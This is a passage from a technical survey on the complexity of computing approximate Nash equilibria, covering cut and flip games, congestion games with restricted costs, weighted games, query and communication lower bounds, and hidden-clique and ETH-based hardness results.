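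Suppose a player has total weight 100. At least 50 of it counts while her layer is moving, and she earns about 25 or more from this part, since she has no move that would earn her much more from it. Her neighbours in lower layers choose their sides later, and in the worst case they all join hers. She then earns 25 and could earn 75 by switching, which is a factor of 3.

For general flip games, a constraint counts for a player only if all its other variables belong to her own layer or higher ones. The adjusted layers ensure that at least 1/k of her total weight counts, and she gets at least about half of that. In the worst case, she therefore gets about 1/(2k) of her total weight, while the other choice would give her the remaining (2k − 1)/(2k). The guarantee is therefore 2k − 1 + ε, which is again 3 + ε for k = 2.

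### Heavy players, light players and freezing

In the layer algorithm, players ignore some of their edges, so a move can lower a player's real utility. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, developed a method that uses only genuine improving moves, originally for games in which players share resources. Three of its four inventors then adapted it to flip games. For cut games, it works as follows:

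1. Divide the players into blocks by total weight. The upper limit of each block is Δ times that of the next one, where Δ is polynomial in n and 1/ε. For 100 players and ε = 0.1, Δ is about 10⁸.
2. Let the players in the heaviest block make q-moves until none remain, where q = 1 + ε/6.
3. Let the players in the heaviest block make p-moves and those in the second block make q-moves, in any order, until none remain. Here p = 3 + 2ε/3, so the heavy players move only if they can more than triple their utility.
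4. Freeze the heaviest block. Repeat step 3 with the second and third blocks, then with the third and fourth, and so on.

When a player's block freezes, she is in equilibrium up to a factor of p, but players in later blocks continue to move. Most of them are too light to affect her utility much. However, the heaviest players in the next block may have almost the same total weight as she does, and could take away most of her utility if they moved after she had frozen. The light players' q-moves prevent this by leaving each block close to an equilibrium before its players become the heavy ones. Large groups of players in such a state have little to gain by moving, even together.

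### Stretch and the factor 3

In a cut game, a group's share of the potential is the total weight of the edges that touch at least one of its players and cross the cut. The stretch is the largest factor by which players in the group could raise this share by switching sides together.

If nobody in the group can improve alone, the stretch is at most 3. Each player who takes part in a joint switch has at least as much weight on cut edges as on uncut edges, since otherwise she would gain by switching alone. When we sum this over these players, each cut edge appears at most twice, once for each endpoint, and each uncut edge appears at least once. So the uncut edges touching these players weigh at most twice as much as the cut edges touching them. Even if the joint switch put all these edges into the cut, the group's share would at most triple. Under the weaker condition that the players have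 no q-moves, the same calculation gives a bound of 1 + 2q, which is 3 + ε/3 for the value of q above.

A path of four nodes a, x, y and b shows that the stretch can be exactly 3. All three edges have weight 1, and a and b are fixed on opposite sides. Suppose x is on a's side and y on b's, so that only the middle edge is in the cut. Both x and y earn 1 from the middle edge, and either would still earn 1 after switching alone. If both switch, all three edges are in the cut.

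The argument that p must exceed the stretch concerns the players who move during one phase. Let P and P′ be their shares of the potential at the start and end of the phase, and let W be the upper limit of the light block. The edges that touch light players have total weight at most nW.

When a heavy player makes her last p-move and earns ℓ afterwards, the potential rises by at least (1 − 1/p)ℓ. Every edge counted in P′ is part of some heavy player's ℓ, unless it touches a light player who has moved. So P′ − P is at least (1 − 1/p)(P′ − nW), which we can rearrange to

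P′ ≥ pP − (p − 1)nW.

At the start of the phase, the heavy players had no q-moves, because they were the light players of the phase before. Their stretch was therefore at most 3 + ε/3, and the light players can add no more than nW, which gives

P′ ≤ (3 + ε/3)P + nW.

Together, the two inequalities imply that (p − 3 − ε/3)P ≤ pnW. The bracket equals ε/3, so P is at most 3pnW/ε. The guarantee of 3 comes from the stretch, because if p were below it, the bracket would be negative and the inequalities would not limit P.

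When P is small, only relatively light members of the heavy block can move. No q-moves were available at the start of the phase, so each heavy player was earning almost half of her total weight or more. The total weights of the players who move therefore add up to only a small multiple of P. For ε = 0.1, no player within a factor of about 1,900 of the block's upper limit moves. Later moves can change a frozen player's utility, or what she would earn by switching, by only about 0.1 per cent of her total weight, so she stays within a factor of 3 + ε of her better choice.

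The bound on P also limits how much the potential can rise in each phase, and every move raises it by a minimum amount, so the number of moves in each phase is bounded. For cut games, the whole process takes O(n³/ε⁴) moves. The constants in the proof are large. With 100 players and ε = 0.1, the bound for a single phase is about 5 × 10¹⁴ moves.

The process can start from any state, so a polynomially long sequence of improving moves leads from each state of a cut game to a (3 + ε)-approximate equilibrium. This is consistent with the binary counter, where the long sequences lead to equilibria with a factor very close to 1. Caragiannis and colleagues believed that the existence of such short sequences in these games was not previously known.

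### Other constraints and missing lower bounds

The bound on the stretch carries over to other flip games. If a player cannot improve, the constraints she would satisfy by switching weigh no more than those she would break. Suppose at most λ of the players in any satisfied constraint could break it by switching alone. Adding these inequalities over the players who switch, as before, shows that the unsatisfied constraints that touch those players weigh at most λ times as much as the satisfied ones, so the stretch is at most λ + 1.

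Either endpoint of a cut edge can break it, so λ is 2. For general constraints, λ can be as large as k. At most one player can break a not-all-equal constraint with three or more literals, so λ is 1. For example, if the literals have the values 0, 0 and 1, only the player with the 1 can make them all equal. Any of the k players can break a parity constraint, but if k is odd and all of them switch, the constraint becomes unsatisfied, which lowers the bound from k + 1 to k.

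In the following table, each guarantee is the stated factor plus any ε > 0:

| Game | Bhalgat and colleagues | Caragiannis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| cut and party affiliation games | 3 | 3 |
| general flip games | 2k − 1 | k + 1 |
| parity constraints, k odd | 2k − 1 | k |
| not-all-equal constraints, at least two literals, k ≥ 3 | 4 | 3 |
| not-all-equal constraints, at least three literals | 3 | 2 |

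For not-all-equal constraints with at least ℓ literals, the earlier guarantee is 2ℓ/(ℓ − 1), which is about 2.22 for ℓ = 10 and also approaches 2 as ℓ grows.

None of these factors has a matching lower bound. The known hardness results for all the games in the table concern exact equilibria. Caragiannis and colleagues give examples in which the stretch reaches each of their bounds, but these limit only what their analysis can prove. In the path of four nodes, the state with a stretch of 3 is an exact equilibrium and is easy to find.

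The guarantees also depend on measuring approximation by what players earn. In Scheder and Tantow's congestion games, each player pays for the violated clauses that contain her variable, and approximate equilibria are hard to find for every approximation factor. If the players instead earn the weight of their satisfied clauses, the game becomes a flip game. A player's earnings in the flip game and her cost in the congestion game always add up to the total weight of her clauses, so the two games have the same exact equilibria. The clauses have at most four variables, so a polynomial-time algorithm can find a (5 + ε)-approximate equilibrium of the flip game. The approximate equilibria differ because a switch that raises a player's earnings from 98 to 99 out of 100, or about one per cent, halves her cost from 2 to 1.

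Lowering the factor of 3 for cut games by the same method would require the light players to end each phase in a state with a lower stretch. Placing them at random puts half of their edge weight in the cut on average, which is at least half of the maximum for the block. But the stretch has to be low for whichever players move in the next phase, and those players are not known in advance. Caragiannis and colleagues could not solve this problem, and the factor for cut games remained at 3 until Caragiannis and Jiang lowered it to 2.7371 in 2022.

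The method cannot bring the factor arbitrarily close to 1 unless P = NP, because a state in which no group can raise its share by more than a tiny factor is a nearly maximum cut, and finding one is NP-hard. This does not imply that approximate equilibria are hard to find, because an equilibrium can have a high stretch. Bhalgat and colleagues had asked whether cut games have a polynomial-time algorithm for every factor above 1, or whether the problem is PLS-complete for factors close to 1. Caragiannis and colleagues ended by asking more broadly, "is there some inapproximability threshold for approximate equilibria?"

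## Since 2008: congestion games with restricted costs

In general congestion games, finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every factor ρ, but the proofs rely on resources whose cost can jump by any factor when one more player uses them. Restricting these jumps makes some approximate equilibria easy to find.

### Symmetric games with bounded jumps

A congestion game is symmetric if all players choose from the same strategies, like drivers who share a starting point and a destination. Its costs have α-bounded jumps if one more user multiplies the cost of a resource by at most α. Chien and Sinclair proved in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (first presented in 2007) that players in symmetric games with bounded jumps quickly reach a ρ-approximate equilibrium for every ρ above 1, if they make only ρ-moves and the player who can lower her cost by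 the largest factor always moves next.

Suppose the mover pays c before her move and c′ after it, and the player with the highest cost pays h. That player could have switched to the mover's new strategy. Each resource would then have had at most one more user than after the actual move, so she would have paid at most αc′. Her cost would have fallen by a factor of at least h/(αc′), which cannot be more than the mover's factor of c/c′. So c is at least h/α.

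With n players, the potential is at most the sum of their costs, and so at most nh. A ρ-move lowers it by more than δc, where δ = 1 − 1/ρ, so each move reduces the potential by at least a fraction δ/(αn). If costs are whole numbers and no player's cost can exceed C, about (αn/δ) · ln(nC) moves are enough. For 100 players, α = 2, δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000,000, this is about 37,000 moves. These games have no inapproximability threshold, although finding an exact equilibrium is still PLS-complete.

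The proof needs both symmetry and bounded jumps. Without bounded jumps, we could make any congestion game symmetric by adding a separate resource to each player's strategies, with a low cost for one user and an extremely high cost for two, and then letting everyone choose from all the strategies. Each player would have to use a different one of the original strategy sets, so the new game would be as hard as the old one. Without symmetry, Skopalik and Vöcking found games with bounded jumps in which every sequence of approximate improving moves from some state is exponentially long. Costs must also be positive. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) proves that the symmetric problem becomes PLS-complete if costs can be positive or negative.

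### Linear and polynomial costs

For games without symmetry, researchers usually restrict costs to polynomials of a fixed degree d with no negative coefficients. Adding a user to a resource then multiplies its cost by at most 2^d. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete even if all costs are linear (d = 1). Caragiannis and colleagues found the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria in these games. It guarantees an approximation factor of 2 + ε for linear costs and d^(O(d)) for degree d.

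The algorithm is the original version of the block-by-block method for flip games. Each player starts with the strategy that would have the lowest cost if nobody else were playing, and that cost determines her block. As in flip games, the guarantee is slightly more than the stretch. Here the stretch is the largest factor by which players who have no good moves individually could lower their share of the potential by moving together.

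For linear costs the stretch is at most 2. Suppose that each resource costs as much as its number of users. Let x be this number at an equilibrium, and y the number at the state with the lowest potential. No player gains by switching to her strategy in the second state, where she would share each resource with at most x others. Adding these conditions over all players gives

Σ x² ≤ Σ y(x + 1),

where the sums run over the resources. Whole numbers satisfy xy ≤ x²/2 − x/2 + y², so we can replace xy and rearrange to get

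Σ x(x + 1)/2 ≤ 2 · Σ y(y + 1)/2.

The left side is the potential at the equilibrium, and the right side is twice the lowest potential.

A game with three players attains this ratio. It has six resources, g₁, g₂, g₃, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the cost of using each is again its number of users. Player 1 chooses either the short strategy {g₁, h₁} or the long strategy {g₂, h₂, h₃}, and the other players' strategies follow by rotating the numbers. If everyone plays short, each player's cost is 2 and the potential is 6. If everyone plays long, each g has one user and each h has two, so each player's cost is 5 and the potential is 12. A player who switched to her short strategy would share its g with one other player and its h with two, so her cost would still be 5. The long strategies therefore form an equilibrium with twice the lowest potential.

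### Changing the costs that players see

*Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, 2020) lowered the stretch by changing the costs that the lighter block responds to. Suppose that in the game above, a resource with a single user has cost 1.5 instead of 1, and the other costs stay the same. A player in the long equilibrium now has a total cost of 5.5 and can reduce it to 5 by switching. Once she does, the other two also gain by switching, and the players reach the state with the lowest potential.

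The modified cost of a resource lies between its true cost and λ times its true cost, where λ is the new stretch, so a player who cannot improve under the modified costs can improve by a factor of at most λ under the true ones. A linear program finds the modified costs with the smallest λ. These costs must work for every group of players, whatever the other players do, because the algorithm moves only two blocks at a time.

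The resulting factors, up to an arbitrarily small ε, appear to be the best known as of 2026:

| Degree of the costs | Earlier factor | Factor with modified costs | Limit for approximating the lowest potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 | 19.54 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 | 65.92 |

The last column comes from *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024), which shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a state whose potential is within this factor of the minimum, and that none can do better unless P = NP. Modified costs with a smaller λ would give a better algorithm for the potential, so this technique cannot get below the last column. An algorithm that does not rely on a low potential might still get below it, because an equilibrium can have a high potential,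 as the long strategies do.

### No known hardness for a constant factor

No hardness result is known for any constant factor above 1 when costs are polynomials of fixed degree (including linear costs) with non-negative coefficients. For linear costs, every factor between 1 and 1.61 is therefore open. Caragiannis and colleagues believed that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of 1 + ε for every ε, at least if ε may shrink polynomially as the game grows.

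Caragiannis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-hard for every approximation factor when costs are linear with a negative constant term, such as 999x − 998, which is 1 for one user and 1000 for two. Skopalik and Vöcking's NAND gates use a resource that is free for one or two users but expensive for three, which is impossible with a linear cost. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore split the output player's "one" strategy into two versions, each of which conflicts with only one of the inputs. The output player can still play one cheaply unless both inputs are one. After similar changes elsewhere, every resource has at most two possible users, so a linear function can match the costs needed for one user and for two.

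With non-negative coefficients, a second user can at most double a linear cost, so this construction fails. It still works for polynomials whose degree grows with the number of players. Cut games, written as congestion games, also have negative constant terms, since an edge of weight w costs w(x − 1). Algorithms for cut games rely on the players' limited choice of strategies rather than on non-negative coefficients.

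Random noise removes the difficulty even for general costs. Giannakopoulos (2023) proved in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* that if independent noise of density at most φ perturbs the costs, any sequence of (1 + ε)-moves reaches a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium in an expected number of moves polynomial in φ, 1/ε and the size of the game. The noise makes extremely small costs unlikely, so a typical move lowers the potential noticeably. As in cut games, however, φ must be enormous for the noise to stay small relative to even the lowest resource costs.

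### Players with different weights

In a weighted congestion game, a player's weight is how much she adds to the load of each resource she uses. A lorry, for example, adds more to traffic than a car. The cost of a resource depends on its total load. Pure equilibria still exist if all costs are linear, but some games with quadratic costs have none.

In *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020), Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues showed that even rather weak approximate equilibria can fail to exist. A small case of their construction has a heavy player of weight 1 and a light player of weight 1/4. Resources a and b cost x at load x, while A and B cost 0.34x⁴. The heavy player chooses {a, A} or {b, B}, and the light player chooses {a, B} or {b, A}, so the two players always share exactly one resource.

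- If they share A or B, the heavy player pays 1 + 0.83 = 1.83. By switching she would pay 1.25 + 0.34 = 1.59.
- If they share a or b, the light player pays about 1.25. By switching she would pay 0.25 + 0.83 = 1.08.

In every state of the game, one of the players can lower her cost by a factor of more than 1.15, so the game has no 1.15-approximate equilibrium. Before 2020, the largest factor for which anyone had found a game with no approximate equilibrium was about 1.153.

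Christodoulou and colleagues obtained larger factors by using many light players and costs of higher degree. When a light player of weight ln d/(2d) joins the heavy player on a resource with cost x^d, the resource's cost rises by a factor of about √d. With suitable costs for the other resources, some player can always improve by a factor of at least √d/(2 ln d) once d is large enough. In the other direction, Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019) proved in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* that a d-approximate equilibrium always exists and that any sequence of d-moves leads to one.

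The threshold for existence therefore lies between roughly √d/ln d and d. For factors below the lower bound, Christodoulou and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has an approximate equilibrium. Their reduction combines a game that has no approximate equilibrium with players who simulate a Boolean circuit, so that the combined game has one only if some input makes the circuit output 1. The problem can be NP-hard because an approximate equilibrium need not exist.

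A threshold for computation would concern factors at which an equilibrium always exists but is hard to find. In unweighted games every threshold would be of this kind, because exact equilibria always exist. In weighted games, the known algorithms are far from the factors at which existence is certain:

| Costs | An approximate equilibrium always exists for | Polynomial-time algorithms achieve |
|---|---|---|
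| linear | 1 | about 2.62 |
| degree d ≥ 2 | d | d^(d+o(d)) |

*Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) gives the factor of (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.62, and *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018) gives the factor for higher degrees. Players can reach a d-approximate equilibrium by making d-moves, but this may take too long.

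Christodoulou and colleagues proved that, for every α below 3^(d/2) (3 when d = 2), it is NP-hard to decide whether even an unweighted game of degree d has an α-approximate equilibrium in which certain players use given strategies. This does not imply that finding an arbitrary approximate equilibrium is hard.

### Mixed equilibria

Allowing players to randomise makes the exact problem easier in cut games, where tossing fair coins is an equilibrium. It may also help in general congestion games, but probably not enough to make the problem tractable. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding a mixed equilibrium is in PLS, and Nash's fixed-point argument places it in PPAD. Theorists believe neither class contains the other, so the problem is unlikely to be complete for either.

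Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in a congestion game is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS. They showed that the problem is equivalent to finding, with exponential precision, a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani had just proved that this second problem is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, and that this class equals CLS (continuous local search).

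Babichenko and Rubinstein's proof uses payoffs that depend on five players at a time. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, extended the result to two simpler classes. The first is congestion games in which players choose routes through a network with linear costs. The second is network coordination games, polymatrix games in which the two endpoints of each edge always receive the same payoff from it. Two actions per player are enough. Cut games are an easy special case.

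The proof starts from the problem of finding a point where gradient descent stops on a quadratic polynomial. The potential of a coordination game with two actions is also a polynomial in the players' probabilities, but it contains no squares, because no player plays against herself. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore represent each variable z by two players with probabilities x and y, and replace z² by xy. This works only if x and y are equal, so they add "control" players to ensure this.

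The game also has pure equilibria, so the reduction must turn these into solutions too. If some control player randomises, the corresponding copies agree and their common values solve the original problem. If none of the control players randomises, their choices form a local optimum of a discrete search over a fine grid, and this also gives a solution.

These hardness results require exponentially small errors. At a constant additive error, an approximate equilibrium is easy to find in every potential game whose potential changes by exactly the mover's gain, provided that players can compute their best responses quickly. If all payoffs are scaled by a common factor to lie between 0 and 1, changing one player's strategy alters the potential by at most 1. Changing the n players' strategies one at a time can turn any state into any other, so the potential varies by at most n. If players move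 one at a time, and only when they gain more than ε, they stop at a pure ε-NE after at most n/ε moves.

The number of moves is polynomial even if ε shrinks like 1/n, so there is no threshold for the additive measure. However, *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strategies in an ε-NE can be far from those in any exact equilibrium. Even with three players, ε may have to be doubly exponentially small to rule this out.

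The additive result also covers the congestion games in which finding an approximate equilibrium is hard for every multiplicative factor. In Skopalik and Vöcking's circuit with α = 10, the cost at each gate is a hundredth of the cost at the previous one. If we scale the largest cost to 1, the players from the third gate onwards can all choose wrong values with regrets far below 0.01, so the circuit no longer computes anything.

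## Since 2009: limits on restricted algorithms and on equilibria with high total payoff

The hardness proofs for mixed equilibria described so far apply only when the allowed error shrinks as the game grows. For constant error, researchers have found obstacles that do not depend on PPAD being hard. Some limit algorithms with restricted access to the payoffs. Others concern the harder task of finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is nearly as high as possible.

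### Asking for payoffs one at a time

In the payoff-query model, an algorithm can access the payoffs only by querying pure profiles. Each query returns every player's payoff at that profile, and the algorithm can use the answers to choose its next query. Only the number of queries is counted, not the computation. With n players and two actions each, 2ⁿ queries reveal the whole game.

Far fewer queries are enough for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random and privately tells each player her action, and no player gains by disobeying. Randomised algorithms find an approximate correlated equilibrium with polynomially many queries, reading only a tiny fraction of the table. Hart and Nisan proved that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many. Their bound also applies to ε-NE, because every ε-NE is an approximate correlated equilibrium. *Well-Supported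 versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2015) gives the error in this bound as 1/2. If players have only two actions, the bound can hold only for smaller errors, because tossing fair coins guarantees an error of at most 1/2 without any queries.

Randomness does not help in the same way with Nash equilibria. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that randomised algorithms also need 2^(Ω(n)) queries to find an ε-WSNE for some constant ε. For two actions per player, the proof gives ε = 1/14,000,000 and a lower bound of 2^(n/22170) queries, which exceeds a thousand only for games with more than 220,000 players.

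For the weaker ε-NE, this argument worked only for an error of about 1/n. Each player in an ε-NE may occasionally choose a bad action, and removing these mistakes from all n strategies can change a player's payoffs greatly. Chen and colleagues solved this by replacing each player with a group that acts by majority. Suppose n is 1,000, ε is 0.01, and one of a player's two actions is worse than the other by more than 0.04. In an ε-NE, each member of that player's group plays the bad action with probability below 1/4, since otherwise the member's regret would exceed 0.01. In a group of 96, the bad action then gets a majority with probability below 1/100,000. Removing these rare outcomes from all 1,000 groups changes payoffs only slightly and leaves a 0.08-WSNE of the original game. The number of players grows by a factor of about log n, so the bound for ε-NE became 2^(Ω(n/log n)). Rubinstein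 later raised it to 2^(Ω(n)), even for weak approximate equilibria.

Babichenko's bound also holds if the algorithm can query expected payoffs under any distribution over profiles, as long as the answers are rounded. With exact answers, one query would be enough. If all payoffs are 0 or 1 and the probabilities of the profiles are proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the binary digits of a player's expected payoff give her entire payoff table.

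None of these bounds applies to algorithms that can read a short description of the game. Goldberg and Roth showed that polynomially many queries suffice to find an ε-WSNE if the game has a description of polynomial length, as graphical games with few neighbours per player do, although their algorithm needs a lot of computation. If approximate equilibria of such games are hard to find, the reason must therefore be the computation required rather than the number of queries.

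### Two players who know only their own payoffs

A two-player game with N actions per player has only N² action profiles, so no lower bound on queries can exceed N². *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) reports that finding an ε-WSNE takes at least N − 1 queries for every ε below 1. This bound does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

The communication model gives the players more information. Alice knows the first player's whole payoff matrix, Bob knows the second's, and they exchange messages until they agree on an ε-NE. Again computation is unlimited, and the model counts only the bits they send. Sending a whole matrix takes about N² bits. By the sampling theorem of Lipton and colleagues, some ε-NE has a description of only about (log N)² bits. Given this profile, each player can check her own regret, so they can confirm that it is an ε-NE with very little communication.

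Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes much more communication. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that for some small constant ε this takes at least N^ε bits, even if the players use randomness. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the bound to N^(2−o(1)), which is close to the number of bits needed to send a whole payoff matrix. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium takes only about N log N bits.

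The proof hides the end of a path in a game:

1. Alice and Bob each hold part of the description of a graph. They can find the next node on a path by exchanging a few bits, but finding the end of a path takes a lot of communication.
2. The path becomes a curve in a cube with about log N dimensions. A continuous function f moves every point of the cube noticeably except near the ends of paths.
3. In the game, Alice chooses a point x and Bob a point y. Alice loses the squared distance between x and y, and Bob the squared distance between y and f(x).
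4. Bob's payoffs must not depend on Alice's part of the graph, so he cannot know f. The players therefore also earn rewards for announcing the node near x and their information about it. In an approximate equilibrium these announcements are almost always correct, and Bob's payoffs can use them to compute f(x).

Randomised strategies barely affect step 3. Alice's expected loss is the squared distance from x to the average of y, plus the variance of y, which she cannot influence, so she must keep x close to that average. Bob must then keep y close to the value of f at that point. This means f hardly moves the point, so it lies near the end of a path.

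Babichenko and Rubinstein were mainly interested in learning, where players repeat a game and adjust their strategies using only their own payoffs and the others' past actions. The number of rounds such a process needs to reach an ε-NE equals the communication complexity of finding one, up to a logarithmic factor. For n players with two actions each, they proved a lower bound of 2^(εn) on this complexity, even if a fraction ε of the players may have larger regrets. So in some games, no such process reaches even this weaker approximate equilibrium in a reasonable time.

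In two-player games, the bounds hold only for a small, unspecified ε. Czumaj and colleagues found a protocol that reaches an error of 0.382 with a number of bits polynomial in log N. Somewhere between these two errors, the number of bits needed stops being polynomial in log N.

An algorithm that has both matrices does not need to communicate, so these results do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for any constant ε. The many-player bound is also compatible with fast computation, because the full payoff table has more than 2ⁿ entries and 2^(εn) is a small power of the table's size. As Deng and colleagues note, Arieli and Babichenko showed how to find a weak approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the table's size if the number of actions and both error parameters are fixed.

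### Hidden cliques

Finding an equilibrium with exactly the highest possible total payoff is NP-hard. The usual obstacle to NP-hardness does not apply, because nobody knows a quick way to check that no equilibrium has a higher total payoff. At constant error, the search by Lipton and colleagues solves the problem in quasi-polynomial time. In 2009, Hazan and Krauthgamer gave the first evidence that this running time is close to the best possible, by relating the problem to finding hidden cliques.

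A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. In the hidden clique problem, we join each pair of n nodes with probability 1/2, then choose k nodes and add all the missing edges among them. The task is to find these k nodes. In a random graph with a million nodes, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n, or 40, nodes. A hidden clique of 100 nodes is much larger than this, so we can find it in quasi-polynomial time by searching all sets of slightly more than 40 nodes. The known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be of order √n, which is 1,000 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that none is known for cliques of smaller order.

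Hazan and Krauthgamer proved that for some small constant ε, finding an ε-NE with nearly the best total payoff is at least as hard as finding a hidden clique of C ln n nodes, for a constant C. Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2013), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, extended this to every constant error below 1/2. For an error of 0.44, their game has the following payoffs:

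| | Column player picks a node | Column player picks an extra action |
|---|---|---|
| Row player picks a node | 0.51 each if the nodes are joined or identical, otherwise 0 each | row player 0, column player 0 or 1 |
| Row player picks an extra action | row player 0 or 1, column player 0 | 1/3 each |

Each "0 or 1" entry is chosen at random when the game is built, with probability 1/3 of being 1, and then stays fixed. If both players choose uniformly from the hidden clique, each earns 0.51, while any extra action would earn close to 1/3. This is an exact equilibrium, and no profile has a higher total payoff.

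Suppose an algorithm finds a 0.44-NE in which the two players' payoffs average at least 0.5099. Their payoffs average at most 1/2 whenever either player picks an extra action, so each must pick a node with probability at least 0.99, and the two nodes must almost always be joined or identical. Both players must also spread their choices over many nodes. There are so many extra actions that, for every small set of nodes, some extra action gives a payoff of 1 against the whole set. If the column player put more than 0.96 of her probability on such a set, the row player could gain more than 0.44 by switching to that action. From the players' strategies we can extract two sets of nodes, each of size ln n up to a constant factor, with at least 5/9 of the pairs between them joined. In a random graph the proportion would be about half, and this excess is enough to recover the clique.

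The argument fails at larger errors. If both players pick the same node, each earns 0.51 but could get 1 by deviating, so each has a regret of 0.49. This profile has the best possible total payoff but gives no information about the clique. Limiting the error to 0.44 excludes it. For errors closer to 1/2, Austrin and colleagues replace 0.51 with a number closer to 1/2 and require the total payoff to be even closer to the best possible.

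### Why one half is sharp here but not in general

The problem becomes easy at an error of exactly 1/2, where Austrin and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a 1/2-NE with total payoff at least that of the best exact equilibrium. Let (x, y) be this exact equilibrium, with payoff r to the row player and c to the column player, and assume that r is at least c. Some column in y is a best response to x and gives the row player at least r against x. If the row player's regret when x is played against this column is at most 1/2, then x and the column form a 1/2-NE with total payoff at least r + c.

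Otherwise r is below 1/2, and the row player's best response to the column earns her more than r + 1/2. As in the simple 1/2 algorithm, she mixes x and this best response equally, which keeps both regrets at most 1/2. She then earns at least r + 1/4, and the column player earns at least c/2. Since c is also below 1/2, the total is at least r + c.

The algorithm does not know x, but it can try every column and use a linear program to find the row strategy with the highest total payoff among those that keep both regrets at most 1/2. So if hidden cliques of logarithmic size are hard to find, 1/2 is the exact inapproximability threshold for this problem. Austrin and colleagues found the same constant for equilibria that use very few actions. Finding a (1/2 − η)-NE in which each player uses at most about (ln n)/2 actions is as hard as finding a hidden clique, even when such an equilibrium exists.

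This does not make 1/2 a threshold for finding an arbitrary ε-NE, since polynomial-time algorithms already reach about 0.309. In the hard games, any pair of extra actions, one for each player, is an exact pure equilibrium, because each player earns 1/3 and would get 0 by switching to a node. An algorithm can output such a pair without looking at the graph. Its total payoff is too low for the constrained problem, but it solves the unconstrained one. Austrin and colleagues warned against treating their results as evidence that arbitrary approximate equilibria are hard to find.

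A high total payoff is also easier to reach if a constant fraction of the best total is enough. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński showed that any polynomial-time algorithm for finding an ε-NE yields another that achieves such a fraction, at any error slightly above ε. Current algorithms therefore make this possible for every error above about 0.31.

### Bounds from satisfiability and from relaxations

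Braverman, Ko and Weinstein replaced the hidden-clique assumption with the exponential time hypothesis and obtained a nearly quasi-polynomial lower bound for some small constant error. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved a slightly stronger bound at much larger errors. For a small constant δ, they showed that an algorithm needs about N^(log N) steps, up to smaller factors in the exponent, to find an ε-NE with

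ε = (1 − 4δ/138)/8

whose total payoff is within δ/552 of the best. This error is always between 0.121 and 0.125.

Their proof starts from free games, in which a referee sends independent random questions to two cooperating players and accepts or rejects their answers. Under the hypothesis, estimating how often the players can win takes quasi-polynomial time. In the corresponding bimatrix game, an action includes a question and an answer, and both players earn more if the referee would accept. An additional zero-sum game makes them choose the questions almost uniformly. Its payoffs lie between −4 and 4, so scaling them to a range of length 1 divides the permitted error by 8. The constant 1/8 comes from this construction, and there is no reason to expect a threshold at that value.

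For every ε below 1/8, the same bound holds for several related questions, such as whether a game has an ε-NE in which both players earn at least a given amount, or in which the row player uses only certain rows. Algorithms published in October 2026 refuted the exponential time hypothesis, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounds based on it still hold under an older and weaker hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

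In 2016, Harrow, Natarajan and Wu proved a bound that does not depend on any unproven hypothesis but covers only one family of algorithms, the sum-of-squares relaxations. These replace the players' unknown probabilities with numbers that stand for averages of products of up to d probabilities. A semidefinite program, which generalises a linear program, takes time N^(O(d)) to find numbers that satisfy certain consistency conditions, but these numbers need not correspond to any real strategies. Harrow and colleagues showed that d must grow roughly like log N to approximate the best total payoff to within a small constant, so the method takes quasi-polynomial time.

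Their proof constructs games in which the relaxation indicates an equilibrium with high total payoff that does not exist. The same approach cannot show that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is hard, because every game has one. Kothari and Mehta (2018) therefore studied algorithms whose only information about the game comes from the relaxation's solution, and which may then test a list of candidate profiles. They proved that, at a small constant error, either the relaxation or the list must have quasi-polynomial size. An algorithm that works directly with the payoff matrices, as the best polynomial-time algorithms do, can avoid this limit if it uses information missing from the relaxation's solution.

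## Since 2015: hardness for two players at a small constant error

In 2015 Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding an ε-NE is PPAD-complete for some constant ε in polymatrix games where every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. The small-support algorithm of Lipton and colleagues makes such a result unlikely for two-player games, so proving hardness for them needs a stronger assumption.

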